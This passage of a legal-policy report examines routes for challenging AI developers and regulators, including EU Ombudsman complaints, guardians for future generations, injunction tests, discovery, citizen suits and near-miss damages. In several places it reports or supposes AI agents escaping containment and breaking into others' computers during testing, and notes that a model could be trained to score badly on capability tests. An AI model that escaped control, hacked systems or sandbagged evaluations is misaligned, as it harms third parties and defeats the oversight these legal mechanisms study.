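The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, can investigate the Commission from outside, either after a complaint or on her own initiative. According to her office, EU citizens, foreigners who live in the EU, companies and associations can all complain about maladministration, meaning poor or unlawful administration, by an EU institution. They don't have to be personally affected, but they must normally have contacted the institution first. A nonprofit that would fail the Plaumann test for standing in the EU courts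 can therefore still get an official to question the Commission.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained in July 2025 about how private standards bodies were writing technical standards for the AI Act. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The group objected that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public could not see who the experts worked for. The harm is diffuse because a weak standard would leave everyone slightly less protected.

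In response to the complaint, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials were registered as observers of the committee's work and did not draft the standards. It had earlier told the campaigners that the department responsible did not receive the minutes directly or hold documents showing the experts' affiliations. Anjinho wrote in a letter of 30 April that important questions about transparency remained (included in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

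On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman closed her case on transparency in the development of EU standards for AI without finding maladministration by the European Commission (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*). She announced two days later that she had nevertheless asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The standards concern high-risk systems such as hiring software, so even complete success in the case would have done little about frontier models.

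Another inquiry did concern general-purpose models. The AI Act requires their developers to keep information about energy consumption up to date, but the accompanying code of practice seemed to exempt them in some circumstances. A member of the European Parliament complained, and the Commission answered that it could only judge the code as a whole. Anjinho asked the Commission to justify that position (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). She closed the inquiry in October by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

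The same kind of complaint might work for safety. If the code of practice let a developer skip a risk assessment that the Act requires, anyone in the EU could ask the Ombudsman to investigate why the Commission had accepted the code. She would examine the Commission's reasoning but would not assess how dangerous the model is.

Four civil society groups have also complained to the European Ombudsman, alleging that the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, has conflicts of interest. Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* quotes a campaigner who says that Snabe owns millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies. Two of the groups want the Commission to cancel the appointment, or say it broke the Commission's own ethics rules. The Ombudsman can investigate whether the Commission followed those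 rules but cannot remove him.

### A secret risk report from X

The hardest test of the Ombudsman's influence so far concerned the social network X. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks they create, and X had sent its first report to the Commission. When someone asked to see the report, the Commission refused, relying on a general presumption that such reports are confidential.

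In November 2025 Anjinho recommended that the Commission assess the report and release as much of it as possible. The Commission refused again, now arguing that it could not judge which parts were commercially sensitive and that the requester had only a private interest. Anjinho rejected both arguments. She pointed out that platforms can enable identity theft and sexual violence, so checking whether they obey the law is not a purely private matter. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman regrets Commission’s handling of access request* (2026) records that she confirmed her finding of maladministration in May 2026. The process had taken nearly 20 months, and she could not make the Commission comply.

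Developers of the most capable AI models also give the Commission information about risk. A journalist or nonprofit could request it, then complain to the Ombudsman if the Commission refused. Her reasoning in the X case would help only partly, because it relied on platforms having to publish their risk reports eventually, and EU law does not require AI developers to publish everything they tell the AI Office.

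If the Commission refuses someone a document, that person can also go to court. They do not have to meet the Plaumann test, because the refusal is addressed to them. This is one of the few ways an ordinary member of the public can sue over the Commission's handling of AI, though winning would get them a document, not remove a model from the market.

The European Ombudsman reports that EU institutions accepted 89 percent of her proposed solutions and 78 percent of her suggestions for improvement in 2025. Those figures probably overstate the influence she would have over a decision about AI. Many complaints concern matters such as an unanswered letter, which an institution can easily fix, whereas restricting a frontier model could bring the Commission into conflict with a rich company and perhaps with the US government.

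The Ombudsman could still help if the Commission closed its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in because it thought the research exemption applied. A nonprofit that could not challenge that decision in court could complain to her, and she could inspect the Commission's file and say whether its reasons were adequate. She would probably leave it to the judges to interpret the exemption.

### Guardians for unborn heirs

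Private law has a much older way to represent people who do not exist yet. Suppose a man leaves money in trust for his daughter during her life and then for her children. If she wants to change the terms before she has children, those possible children have an interest in the outcome but nobody to defend it. A court can appoint a guardian *ad litem* to represent them in that lawsuit only. California's Probate Code, for example, allows this for an unborn person whose interests would otherwise be inadequately represented.

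The guardian can examine the proposal, hire a lawyer and object. In England, a judge can also approve a change to a trust on behalf of unborn beneficiaries, but usually only if it benefits them. In *Re Weston's Settlements* (1968), the Court of Appeal refused to let a family move two trusts to Jersey, which would have saved about £163,000 in tax. Lord Denning thought the children might be better off growing up in England, even with less money. Judges are therefore willing to consider more than money when deciding what benefits future people.

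A judge could in principle appoint such a guardian in an AI case. For instance, if the nonprofits in San Francisco reached a hearing on an injunction, a guardian might argue for people born after 2100. The judge would also have to decide what outcome the guardian should seek. The unborn heirs of one family generally share an interest in the trust keeping its value, but people born in 2100 may have conflicting interests in AI.

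Guardianship is less useful for starting a case, because a guardian for everyone born after 2100 would first have to find a legal right to enforce. In *Juliana*, the climate scientist James Hansen joined the young plaintiffs as a guardian for future generations. An appeals court ruled against them in 2020 without deciding whether he could act for people not yet born.

### A river that can sue

A 2017 New Zealand law made the Whanganui River a legal person, called Te Awa Tupua. The law settled a claim by Māori tribes along the river, who had disputed the government's control of it since the nineteenth century. Two people act together as its guardian. The tribes with interests in the river nominate one, and the government nominates the other.

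Because the river is a legal person, its guardian can own property and go to court in its name. The guardian does not need to find a person injured by pollution, because the river is the plaintiff and damage to it counts as an injury. The guardian can also sue a private company, whereas the European Ombudsman cannot take complaints against one.

Officials have to take account of the river's legal status when they make decisions that affect it, but they can still approve a project that the river's guardian opposes. The 2017 law also left existing permits in place, including one that lets a hydroelectric scheme divert water from the headwaters until 2039.

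A parliament could similarly declare that the public has a shared interest in reliable information and appoint someone to sue companies that damage it. But while a river has banks and a chemist can measure what a factory has put into it, there is no agreed way to define the boundaries of a country's public information or measure how much one chatbot has damaged it. This approach would fit a loss of human control over AI even less well, because a risky training run doesn't damage anything comparable to the river before the disaster happens.

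### Whether any office could challenge a company

In the earlier example, a company's engineers think its next model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control. The Welsh commissioner could not review the company's decision to train the model, because the company is not a public body listed in the Act. The European Ombudsman could ask the Commission why it had not acted, but could not demand the company's test results. Israel's commissioner could have proposed a law against such training, but the Knesset would have had to pass it.

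Fülöp came closest to having power over companies, because he could call on private polluters to stop. His office dealt with the environment, so this power might have helped against a data centre that was draining a river, but would not have helped against a model whose only danger was what it might do after training.

These offices could do more if a public body bought the finished model, paid for the research behind it or approved the data centre. They could then ask for the evidence behind that decision and publish an objection. A company that depends on public contracts might change its plans in response, but one that sells mainly to private customers could ignore the objection.

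Lawmakers could give such an office power over companies, as regulators and attorneys general already have. Israel's and Hungary's experience suggests that the office would also need protection from the government that created it. Two cases are too few to prove that powerful guardians never last, and Hungary's new government of 2010 weakened other institutions too. Still, a guardian who delayed a profitable AI model would probably annoy more people than Shoham did by delaying a bill.

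## What a case must still prove once it is admitted

A court can order a company to stop training a model, which no guardian or ombudsman can do, but standing only gets a plaintiff a hearing. The judge must still find that the company broke a legal duty, and then decide whether an injunction would be justified and workable. Hetzscholdt thinks that the San Francisco nonprofits have substantial evidence of real safety problems, but that they will find it considerably harder to justify the injunction they want.

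### A legal duty not to build

Where no statute forbids building a dangerous AI model, plaintiffs must rely on older, more general duties, such as the duty to take reasonable care. In lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, OpenAI is disputing how far this duty extends. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also denies that ChatGPT is a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

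Those defences work less well when a company's own agents break into someone else's computers during a test. No customer committed the crime, and the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. But negligence law mainly compensates people for damage that has already happened, so it offers little against a model that has not caused any.

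Public nuisance law can address a danger earlier. Florida's September motion called OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man," according to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). But several courts have recently narrowed public nuisance law in opioid cases. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court objected that Johnson & Johnson had no control over its pills after selling them. In 2024, Ohio's highest court ruled that a state product liability statute had abolished such claims, which meant that a $650 million judgment against three pharmacy chains could not stand.

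Two opioid cases under California law had opposite results. In 2021 a judge in Orange County cleared four drug makers because local governments had not shown that misleading marketing led doctors to write inappropriate prescriptions. In 2022 a federal judge found Walgreens liable in San Francisco because its pharmacies had filled suspicious prescriptions without proper checks. A developer that tests hacking agents without their usual safeguards looks rather like Walgreens, while one that has merely built a very capable model looks more like the drug makers, since a plaintiff would have trouble tracing any public harm to that developer.

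Oklahoma's point about control favours plaintiffs while a model is being trained, because only the company controls it until it escapes or is released. Nuisance law may therefore fit a decision to develop a model better than a decision to deploy it, which is unusual.

The nonprofits also call frontier development "unfair" under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). The companies will probably answer that California's legislators considered frontier AI in 2025 and chose transparency rules, in SB 53, over a halt. In *Cel-Tech*, the California Supreme Court said that a practice the legislature has permitted cannot be unfair, but that failing to forbid a practice is different from permitting it. SB 53 does not authorise anyone to train a model, so the companies' answer should not defeat the claim outright. It could still influence a judge weighing the harm of frontier development against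 its benefits.

### Whether a halt belongs to legislatures

A judge who thinks the danger is real may still think that elected politicians should decide whether to stop it. Federal courts formalize this idea in the political question doctrine. Under *Baker v. Carr* (1962), they decline to decide a dispute if, for example, the Constitution leaves it to another branch or there is no workable legal standard for resolving it. In 2007 a federal judge in San Francisco used the doctrine to dismiss a nuisance suit that California's attorney general had brought against six carmakers over global warming. He saw no standard for deciding how much carbon dioxide from cars was unreasonable. A judge would have similar trouble deciding how capable an AI model may reasonably be.

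The federal doctrine does not bind state courts, but California judges can decline to apply the UCL when a case would involve them in complicated policy decisions. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a state appeals court declined to decide whether nursing homes had enough nurses, partly because a public agency already supervised staffing. That reason is weaker in AI cases, since no California agency approves frontier models.

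The companies can also point out that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a milder measure in 2024, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Congress may act too, because the Democrats who won control of it in November stress the need to regulate AI, according to Ali Swenson of the Associated Press. Even a failed lawsuit might help legislators. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thinks Florida's case signals to lawmakers which problems may deserve a statutory ban.

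Plaintiffs can reply that judges have long shut down dangerous private businesses. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a hazardous waste site and dig up the buried waste, even though state regulators had given the company permits and much of the feared harm had not yet happened. Experts had warned, among other things, that the ground above an old coal mine might sink and let chemicals escape.

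But a waste site is one place with one owner. Bonta's request that OpenAI secure its tests is fairly close to the Wilsonville case. The freeze the nonprofits want would cover every more capable model from five developers, however carefully built, and this does resemble legislation.

### Weighing harms before the trial

A full trial could take years, so plaintiffs who fear the next model need a preliminary injunction, which restrains the defendant until the court decides the case. A federal judge grants one only if the plaintiff meets the four-part test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008):

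- The plaintiff is likely to win the case.
- The plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
- The balance of hardships between the two sides favours the plaintiff.
- The order is in the public interest.

*Winter* concerned the US Navy's use of sonar near whales. The Supreme Court lifted restrictions on the Navy and said a "possibility" of irreparable harm was not enough to justify them.

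California's state courts are more flexible. They weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning together with the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, so a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker one on the other. They also presume that harm to the public outweighs harm to the defendant when a public body will probably prove a breach of a law that authorises injunctions. Bonta might benefit from that presumption, but the nonprofits would not.

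Federal judges have denied preliminary injunctions in two prominent AI cases. In its *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused Elon Musk's request to bar OpenAI from various business activities. The judge instead offered an early trial on the central claims, a sensible response when it is hard to tell who will win. In March 2026 another federal judge refused to suspend a California law on training data while Musk's company xAI challenged it. The judge criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). People who fear a catastrophe have to rely on hypotheticals much more than xAI did.

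In a 1986 case about medical supplies, Judge Richard Posner reduced the choice to a formula. A judge should grant the injunction if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing the injunction, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting it.

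Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state asks for a one-year freeze and has a 20 percent chance of winning its case. The freeze would cost the developers $10 billion. Refusing it would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would cost the public $50 trillion, so Hp is $50 billion. The left side is 0.2 × $50 billion, or $10 billion, and the right side is 0.8 × $10 billion, or $8 billion. The left side is larger, so the judge should grant the freeze. If the state's chance of winning were 15 percent, the left side would be $7.5 billion and the right side $8.5 billion, so the judge should refuse.

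P is separate from the probability of the disaster, which is 1 in 1,000 and already part of Hp. Using that probability as P too would count it twice and shrink the left side from $10 billion to $50 million. One can also be high while the other is low. P might be high if a company's agents plainly broke a law against hacking, even if nobody expected a catastrophe. It would be close to zero if a company trained a very dangerous model without breaking any law.

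If Hp is very large, the formula would let anyone with a barely arguable legal claim and a frightening enough prediction stop an industry. At the regulators' figure of roughly $10 million per death, the deaths of 8 billion people would count as a loss of $80,000 trillion, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of that loss would count as $80 trillion. If a freeze would cost the developers $10 billion, the judge should grant it under the formula whenever the state had more than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of winning.

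The *Winter* test mostly prevents this, because the plaintiff must be likely to win and likely to suffer the harm, however large the product of the numbers is. The developers could also make extreme predictions. Suppose they persuaded the judge that a freeze would let a careless foreign rival take the lead, and that this created an equal 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction. Hd would then be about $80 trillion too, and the state would need a better than even chance of winning. The formula's result would then depend almost entirely on two guesses that nobody can check.

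Still, in the Wilsonville case, Justice Howard Ryan wrote separately that a court should accept a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is severe. That seems right, provided the plaintiff also has a serious legal claim and evidence of a specific danger.

Another difficulty for a nonprofit is that its own harm is mostly lost staff time. It has to argue the danger to everyone else as a matter of public interest, whereas a state can count that danger as harm to its own people.

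Florida argues that the usual conflict between the two sides hardly exists, because OpenAI and Sam Altman "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (quoted in Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). But an order that bound only OpenAI would hurt OpenAI far more than a slowdown that also bound its rivals.

After a trial, P drops out, because the court has decided who is right. The judge normally still weighs the hardships before granting a permanent injunction, unless legislators have already decided how to balance them. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam to save a small fish because the Endangered Species Act did not let courts weigh the costs. Congress later exempted the dam. An AI statute with an equally firm prohibition would spare plaintiffs most of this balancing.

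### Evidence about unreleased models

Plaintiffs who want to stop a model in training have usually never seen it, and developers guard even basic facts about training. For example, xAI called its training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

In American lawsuits, discovery lets each side demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. A judge can protect trade secrets by letting only lawyers and approved experts read them. The nonprofits could ask for internal test results, logs of escaped agents and emails in which engineers objected to a training run. But the companies can first ask the judge to dismiss the case and to postpone discovery in the meantime, so the model may be on sale before the nonprofits get the documents.

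Companies can also demand documents from their critics. During its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin of Encode, a three-person nonprofit that had supported some of Musk's arguments in court. OpenAI requested all of his private communications about SB 53. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) reports that Calvin called this intimidation. A small group that sues an AI company should expect similar demands and the resulting legal bills.

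Like Bonta, the Federal Trade Commission can demand documents without suing first. It did so on 14 October 2026, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. But what the agency receives may stay confidential for years. SB 53 makes large developers publish transparency reports, but only when they deploy a model, which is too late for someone who wants to stop its training.

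Some of the most useful evidence comes from developers. According to Boone, Bonta cites a recent OpenAI research report that found more capable models harder to supervise. Florida quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September. According to Slashdot, he sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His statement addresses timing, which judges care about, but "meaningful" could mean almost any probability.

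Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs quote an investor filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Securities law punishes false statements in such filings, so a judge may take the warning more seriously than a statement in an interview. But lawyers write these warnings to protect a company from its shareholders and tend to include everything that might go wrong. The warning also concerns how large the harm could be, not how likely it is.

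### Writing an order that a judge can enforce

A judge can punish a company for disobeying an injunction only if the injunction makes clear what the company must not do. The nonprofits want to bar systems "more capable" than each developer's best on the day they sued, but a new model may be better at chemistry and worse at law. A limit on computing power would be easy to check, yet it would miss gains from better training methods and from tools added to an existing model without further training. Test scores measure ability more directly, but a company could train a model to score badly. A list of forbidden abilities, such as breaking into a protected network unaided, would address the danger most directly, though someone may have to build the model to find out whether it has them.

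The limit's starting point is also awkward. EconoTimes describes it as each developer's most capable "systems" at the time of filing, which could include unreleased ones. If so, the company with the most powerful unreleased model on 12 November would get the highest limit.

Monitoring is probably the easier part. The 2002 judgment that settled the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft set up a committee of three software experts with access to the company's source code. A similar committee could inspect a developer's training logs and chip use. But it would need people with rare skills, and many of them work for the defendants or own shares in them.

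Fines may not deter a rich company. Intentionally violating a UCL injunction costs up to $6,000 a day, or about $2.2 million a year, and only public prosecutors can collect the money. A judge can also punish contempt with up to five days in jail, which executives might take more seriously. But large companies rarely defy judges openly, and would be more likely to argue that the new model was not "more capable".

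An injunction generally binds only the defendants and people who knowingly help them break it. Other developers in the United States and China could continue, and engineers could leave to start a new company. This problem, which helped to defeat Hunt, would come up again when a judge chose a remedy, because a freeze that mostly moved the work elsewhere would prevent little of the danger while still imposing its full burden.

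Florida's demand for guardrails that a third party has approved avoids some of these problems, because the judge would not have to measure capability. Much would then depend on who chose the third party.

### Free speech and federal law

The US Constitution's First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, including by court order. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that this protection covers source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. AI companies want similar protection for chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. OpenAI has also raised a First Amendment defence in a suit over the Florida State shooting. One victim's widow replied that the First Amendment cannot protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's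 *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Training a model in private communicates very little, so a judge could reasonably treat it as conduct rather than speech. A break-in is not speech. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is closer to publishing a text, and American judges almost never let the government stop a publication in advance.

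Courts have issued such an order at least once because of a possible catastrophe. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, because he thought wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear annihilation. Six months later a newspaper published similar information, and the government dropped the case. Plaintiffs could cite the ruling to show that the risk of extreme harm can outweigh even free speech, but the case also shows that an order can quickly become pointless when someone it doesn't cover does what it forbids.

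An order to disclose safety tests would face the opposite objection, that a state may not force a company to speak. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that xAI made this argument against the training-data law. But a company that must publish test results can still build the model, so a judge would probably find disclosure easier to justify than a ban.

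Federal law can also override state law. According to Jones Day, Maryland's highest court recently ended climate lawsuits against oil companies for this reason. AI companies will surely cite the ruling, since their models, like emissions, cross state borders. But Congress has regulated air pollution in detail for decades and has passed nothing comparable for frontier AI.

The companies might argue instead that a state freeze would interfere with foreign policy, because President Trump wants rapid development to keep the country ahead of China. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance that conflicted with the president's diplomacy. But the president had signed agreements with foreign governments in that case, and a general wish to stay ahead is a much weaker basis for the argument. The companies could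 also cite the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September 2026, but EconoTimes reports that it contains no mandatory timeline or sanction. It also calls for developers to commission outside safety checks, which would help Florida more than OpenAI.

The Justice Department could sue a state directly, as it sued Minnesota in May 2026 over that state's climate case. It would first have to show an injury of its own, and federal judges in Hawaii and Michigan have dismissed similar suits because it had none.

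## Proposals for new rights to sue

A legislature could remove many of these obstacles by giving AI developers a specific duty and saying who may enforce it. Some proposals would let almost anyone sue before a disaster happens. But most recent American bills that allow private lawsuits would help only people an AI system has already harmed.

| Proposal | Who could sue | What triggers the right | Risk the challenger must show | What a court could order | What keeps out weak cases |
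|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public right to challenge AI decisions | Anyone | A decision that skipped a required assessment or broke AI law | None | A new decision | The need for a definite legal breach |
| Citizen suit in a US federal court | Anyone whom the breach injures or soon will | A continuing breach of a safety standard | Enough to count as a personal injury | Compliance, and penalties for the Treasury | Advance notice and the injury requirement |
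| Public advocate | One official | A breach of the laws the advocate enforces | Whatever the statute sets | An injunction | The advocate's judgement |
| Damages for near misses | Someone hurt in a smaller accident | An accident that could have become a catastrophe | A plausible path to catastrophe | Money | The need for an actual injury |

### Public rights from environmental law

Smuha separates harm to individuals, groups and society. Suppose police cameras misidentify Black people more often than white people. A man whom officers wrongly stop suffers an individual harm, and all the people the cameras misidentify suffer a collective one. The cameras also cause a societal harm, because even people they never scan have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

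Smuha argues that society cannot rely on injured individuals to protect it, partly because they may not know that an AI system harmed them, or may have agreed to the practice. Someone who trades personal data for a free app may be happy with the exchange even if a political campaign later uses the data to manipulate other voters.

Smuha borrows remedies from European environmental law. Before a public body designed or bought an AI system, it would have to publish an assessment of the likely effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and let the public comment. A public agency would track AI's long-term effects, as the European Environment Agency does for the environment. Anyone could ask the authorities for information about the AI they use. Anyone could also challenge a decision in court, without having to show harm, if officials had skipped the assessment, shut out the public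 or broken AI law. The Aarhus Regulation already gives environmental groups a similar right.

The EU has adopted part of this. Smuha was criticising the 2021 draft of the AI Act, which did not let the public complain to regulators. The final Act does, and it will require public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use most high-risk systems, but it does not add a general right to go to court. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, finds that EU rules still do not cover the cumulative effects of lawful AI on society. A right to challenge unlawful decisions would not cover those effects either, because nobody has broken a rule.

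The proposal also fits governments better than AI developers. Smuha suggests exploring whether to extend it to private companies whose AI significantly affects society, such as social media platforms, while respecting their business secrets. A frontier model could affect society at least as much as a social network, but its developer would probably claim that most of the useful evidence about it is a business secret.

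### A missing assessment as grounds for a lawsuit

When a law requires a risk assessment, a challenger can win by showing that the assessment is missing or inadequate, without proving how likely the harm is, as in the Kenyan identity-card case. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, and opponents of pipelines, dams and railways have sued on this basis ever since.

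An AI version might require a developer, before a large training run, to publish how it will contain the model, what could happen if containment fails, and which outsiders have reviewed these claims. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already require some disclosure but leave it to attorneys general to seek penalties.

A law like this regulates only the process by which a developer makes decisions. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a ski resort, the US Supreme Court said that the 1970 Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise" decisions. A developer that honestly published a 5 percent risk of catastrophe could continue training unless another law prohibited it.

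A court will not necessarily pause an activity because an assessment is missing. In *Winter*, environmental groups complained that the Navy had not prepared a full environmental study, but the Supreme Court still lifted restrictions on its sonar training. The assessment might matter more outside court, since investors, insurers and legislators would also read it.

### Citizen suits and the injury that Congress cannot remove

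Congress has let private citizens help enforce pollution law since the Clean Air Act of 1970. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, someone who wants to sue a factory for breaching its permit must usually give 60 days' notice to the company, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency. She generally cannot go ahead if the company complies within that time, or if the government is already diligently pursuing it in court. If she wins, a judge can order the company to comply, pay penalties to the Treasury and cover her legal costs.

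The injury a plaintiff needs can be modest. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a company had exceeded its limit for discharging mercury into a South Carolina river 489 times. The trial judge found no proven harm to the environment. But people who lived nearby had stopped swimming and fishing there because they reasonably feared the pollution, and the Supreme Court held that this was enough.

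Congress could similarly set containment standards for AI tests and let people sue developers that breach them. A platform already attacked by escaped agents could probably sue over continuing breaches without proving that the next attack would succeed. Someone who fears human extinction would have more difficulty because, unlike the swimmers who gave up a particular river, she may have changed nothing in her life.

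Congress can relax the federal requirements of immediacy and redressability by creating a procedural right, like the one that helped Massachusetts in its climate case. Relaxing them makes sense because nobody can know what officials would have decided if they had followed the procedure. But in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, the Supreme Court called injury in fact "a hard floor" that no statute can remove. One reason, which the Court gave in *Lujan*, is that the Constitution makes the president, not private citizens, responsible for seeing that federal law is carried out.

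The False Claims Act, an old law, lets private people sue in the government's name over fraud against it, even if they were not harmed themselves, and keep up to 30 percent of the money. In a 2000 case about Vermont's environmental agency, the Supreme Court reasoned that the government had in effect assigned part of its own claim to the person suing. Congress could offer a similar share of the penalty when a developer conceals a safety incident, which might appeal to employees who know about one. But this method transfers a claim for money, so it would not obviously let anyone stop a training run. Some judges also doubt that it is constitutional.

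State legislatures have more freedom than Congress to create new rights to sue. Michigan's Environmental Protection Act of 1970 lets any person sue over conduct that is likely to pollute or destroy natural resources. A state could write a similar law about conduct likely to cause a loss of control over AI. An ordinary resident would then have a better chance of challenging a training run than under any law Congress could enact, although she would still have to prove that the loss of control was likely.

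### An advocate who could sue developers

The Welsh commissioner for future generations can only advise, and Hungary's original commissioner could go to court mainly over the environment. A legislature could give an AI advocate more power, including the right to demand test results from developers and sue them over risks to people alive now or born later. None of the main AI bills in Congress appears to propose this.

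New Jersey's Department of the Public Advocate shows how such an office might work. From 1974 it could sue to protect rights that belonged to a broad class of the state's citizens. Stanley Van Ness, the Public Advocate, sued on behalf of the public rather than a particular bather, and in 1978 he persuaded the state's highest court to make the seaside town of Deal open its whole beach to non-residents. But politicians abolished the department in 1994, revived it about a decade later and abolished it again in 2010.

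An AI advocate would be less likely than an attorney general to give up a demand about dangerous models in exchange for better parental controls, because the office would have no other job. The advocate would need a secure budget and term, and a law to enforce. A federal advocate might not get a secure term, because the Supreme Court held in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) that Congress could not protect that agency's single director from dismissal by the president. A president who wanted rapid AI development could probably replace an advocate who obstructed it. A state could give its advocate more independence, but the advocate would have less power over companies elsewhere.

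### Damages for near misses

Lawsuits cannot compensate people after the worst AI disasters, because the dead cannot collect damages and a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company that caused it. A developer with $500 billion in assets loses no more by causing a $50 trillion disaster than a $500 billion one, so the threat of damages gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster.

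In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of catastrophe when their systems cause smaller accidents. If an AI system did limited damage that could plausibly have become catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages to reflect that risk. The victim would not have to show malice or recklessness. Weil would also hold developers of the most dangerous systems liable without proof of carelessness, and require them to carry insurance.

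Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per death, the disaster would cost $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $100 million. Suppose the model also has a 1 percent chance of a near miss, such as an escape that damages a few servers. If a near miss cost the developer an extra $10 billion, the developer's expected cost would also be $100 million. The developer would have a financial reason to spend up to that amount on removing the danger.

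This deals with standing, because the owner of the damaged servers has an ordinary loss and can make the developer pay for a risk to everyone. But a developer might prevent small escapes cheaply and do nothing about the larger danger. Weil would therefore set the highest damages where preventing the small accident would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A court would have very little data for estimating how much it would reduce that risk, or for estimating the two probabilities in the example.

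The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the servers cost $1 million to repair, that would normally limit punitive damages to about $9 million, not $10 billion. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not punish a company for harming people outside the case. A legislature might do better with a penalty paid to the state.

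The legal scholar Ramakrishnan objects that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, although everyone else relies on them to do so. Ramakrishnan considers liability after harm occurs inadequate by itself and wants regulation in advance. LawAI, a legal research group, partly answers the objection by recommending that Congress require developers to test for unexpected abilities and report harms, so that they could not protect themselves by choosing not to investigate. It also recommends that developers' obligations depend partly on whether a harm can be contained and remedied.

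### Bills with and without private suits

American policy has shifted towards liability. A federal framework described by The Fulcrum urged Congress to avoid open-ended liability and not to blame developers when other people misuse their tools. By October 2026, however, the White House wanted to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Experts warned that existing law might not cover agents that go rogue. Eastland expects conflicts over who pays (2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

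The *AI LEAD Act*, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would let individuals, groups and attorneys general sue in federal court for damages and injunctions over a broad range of harms, including financial loss and serious emotional distress. But claimants must prove that the developer's carelessness, broken promise or defective product harmed them. The harm must also come from the "use" of an AI system, so if an agent escaped during testing and attacked a company's servers, the company might have to argue that testing counts as use. Stronger state laws would remain in force.

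Other proposals respond to the break-ins of summer 2026. Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the draft as helping people whom AI has already harmed, which would suit Hugging Face far better than Tamlyn Hunt.

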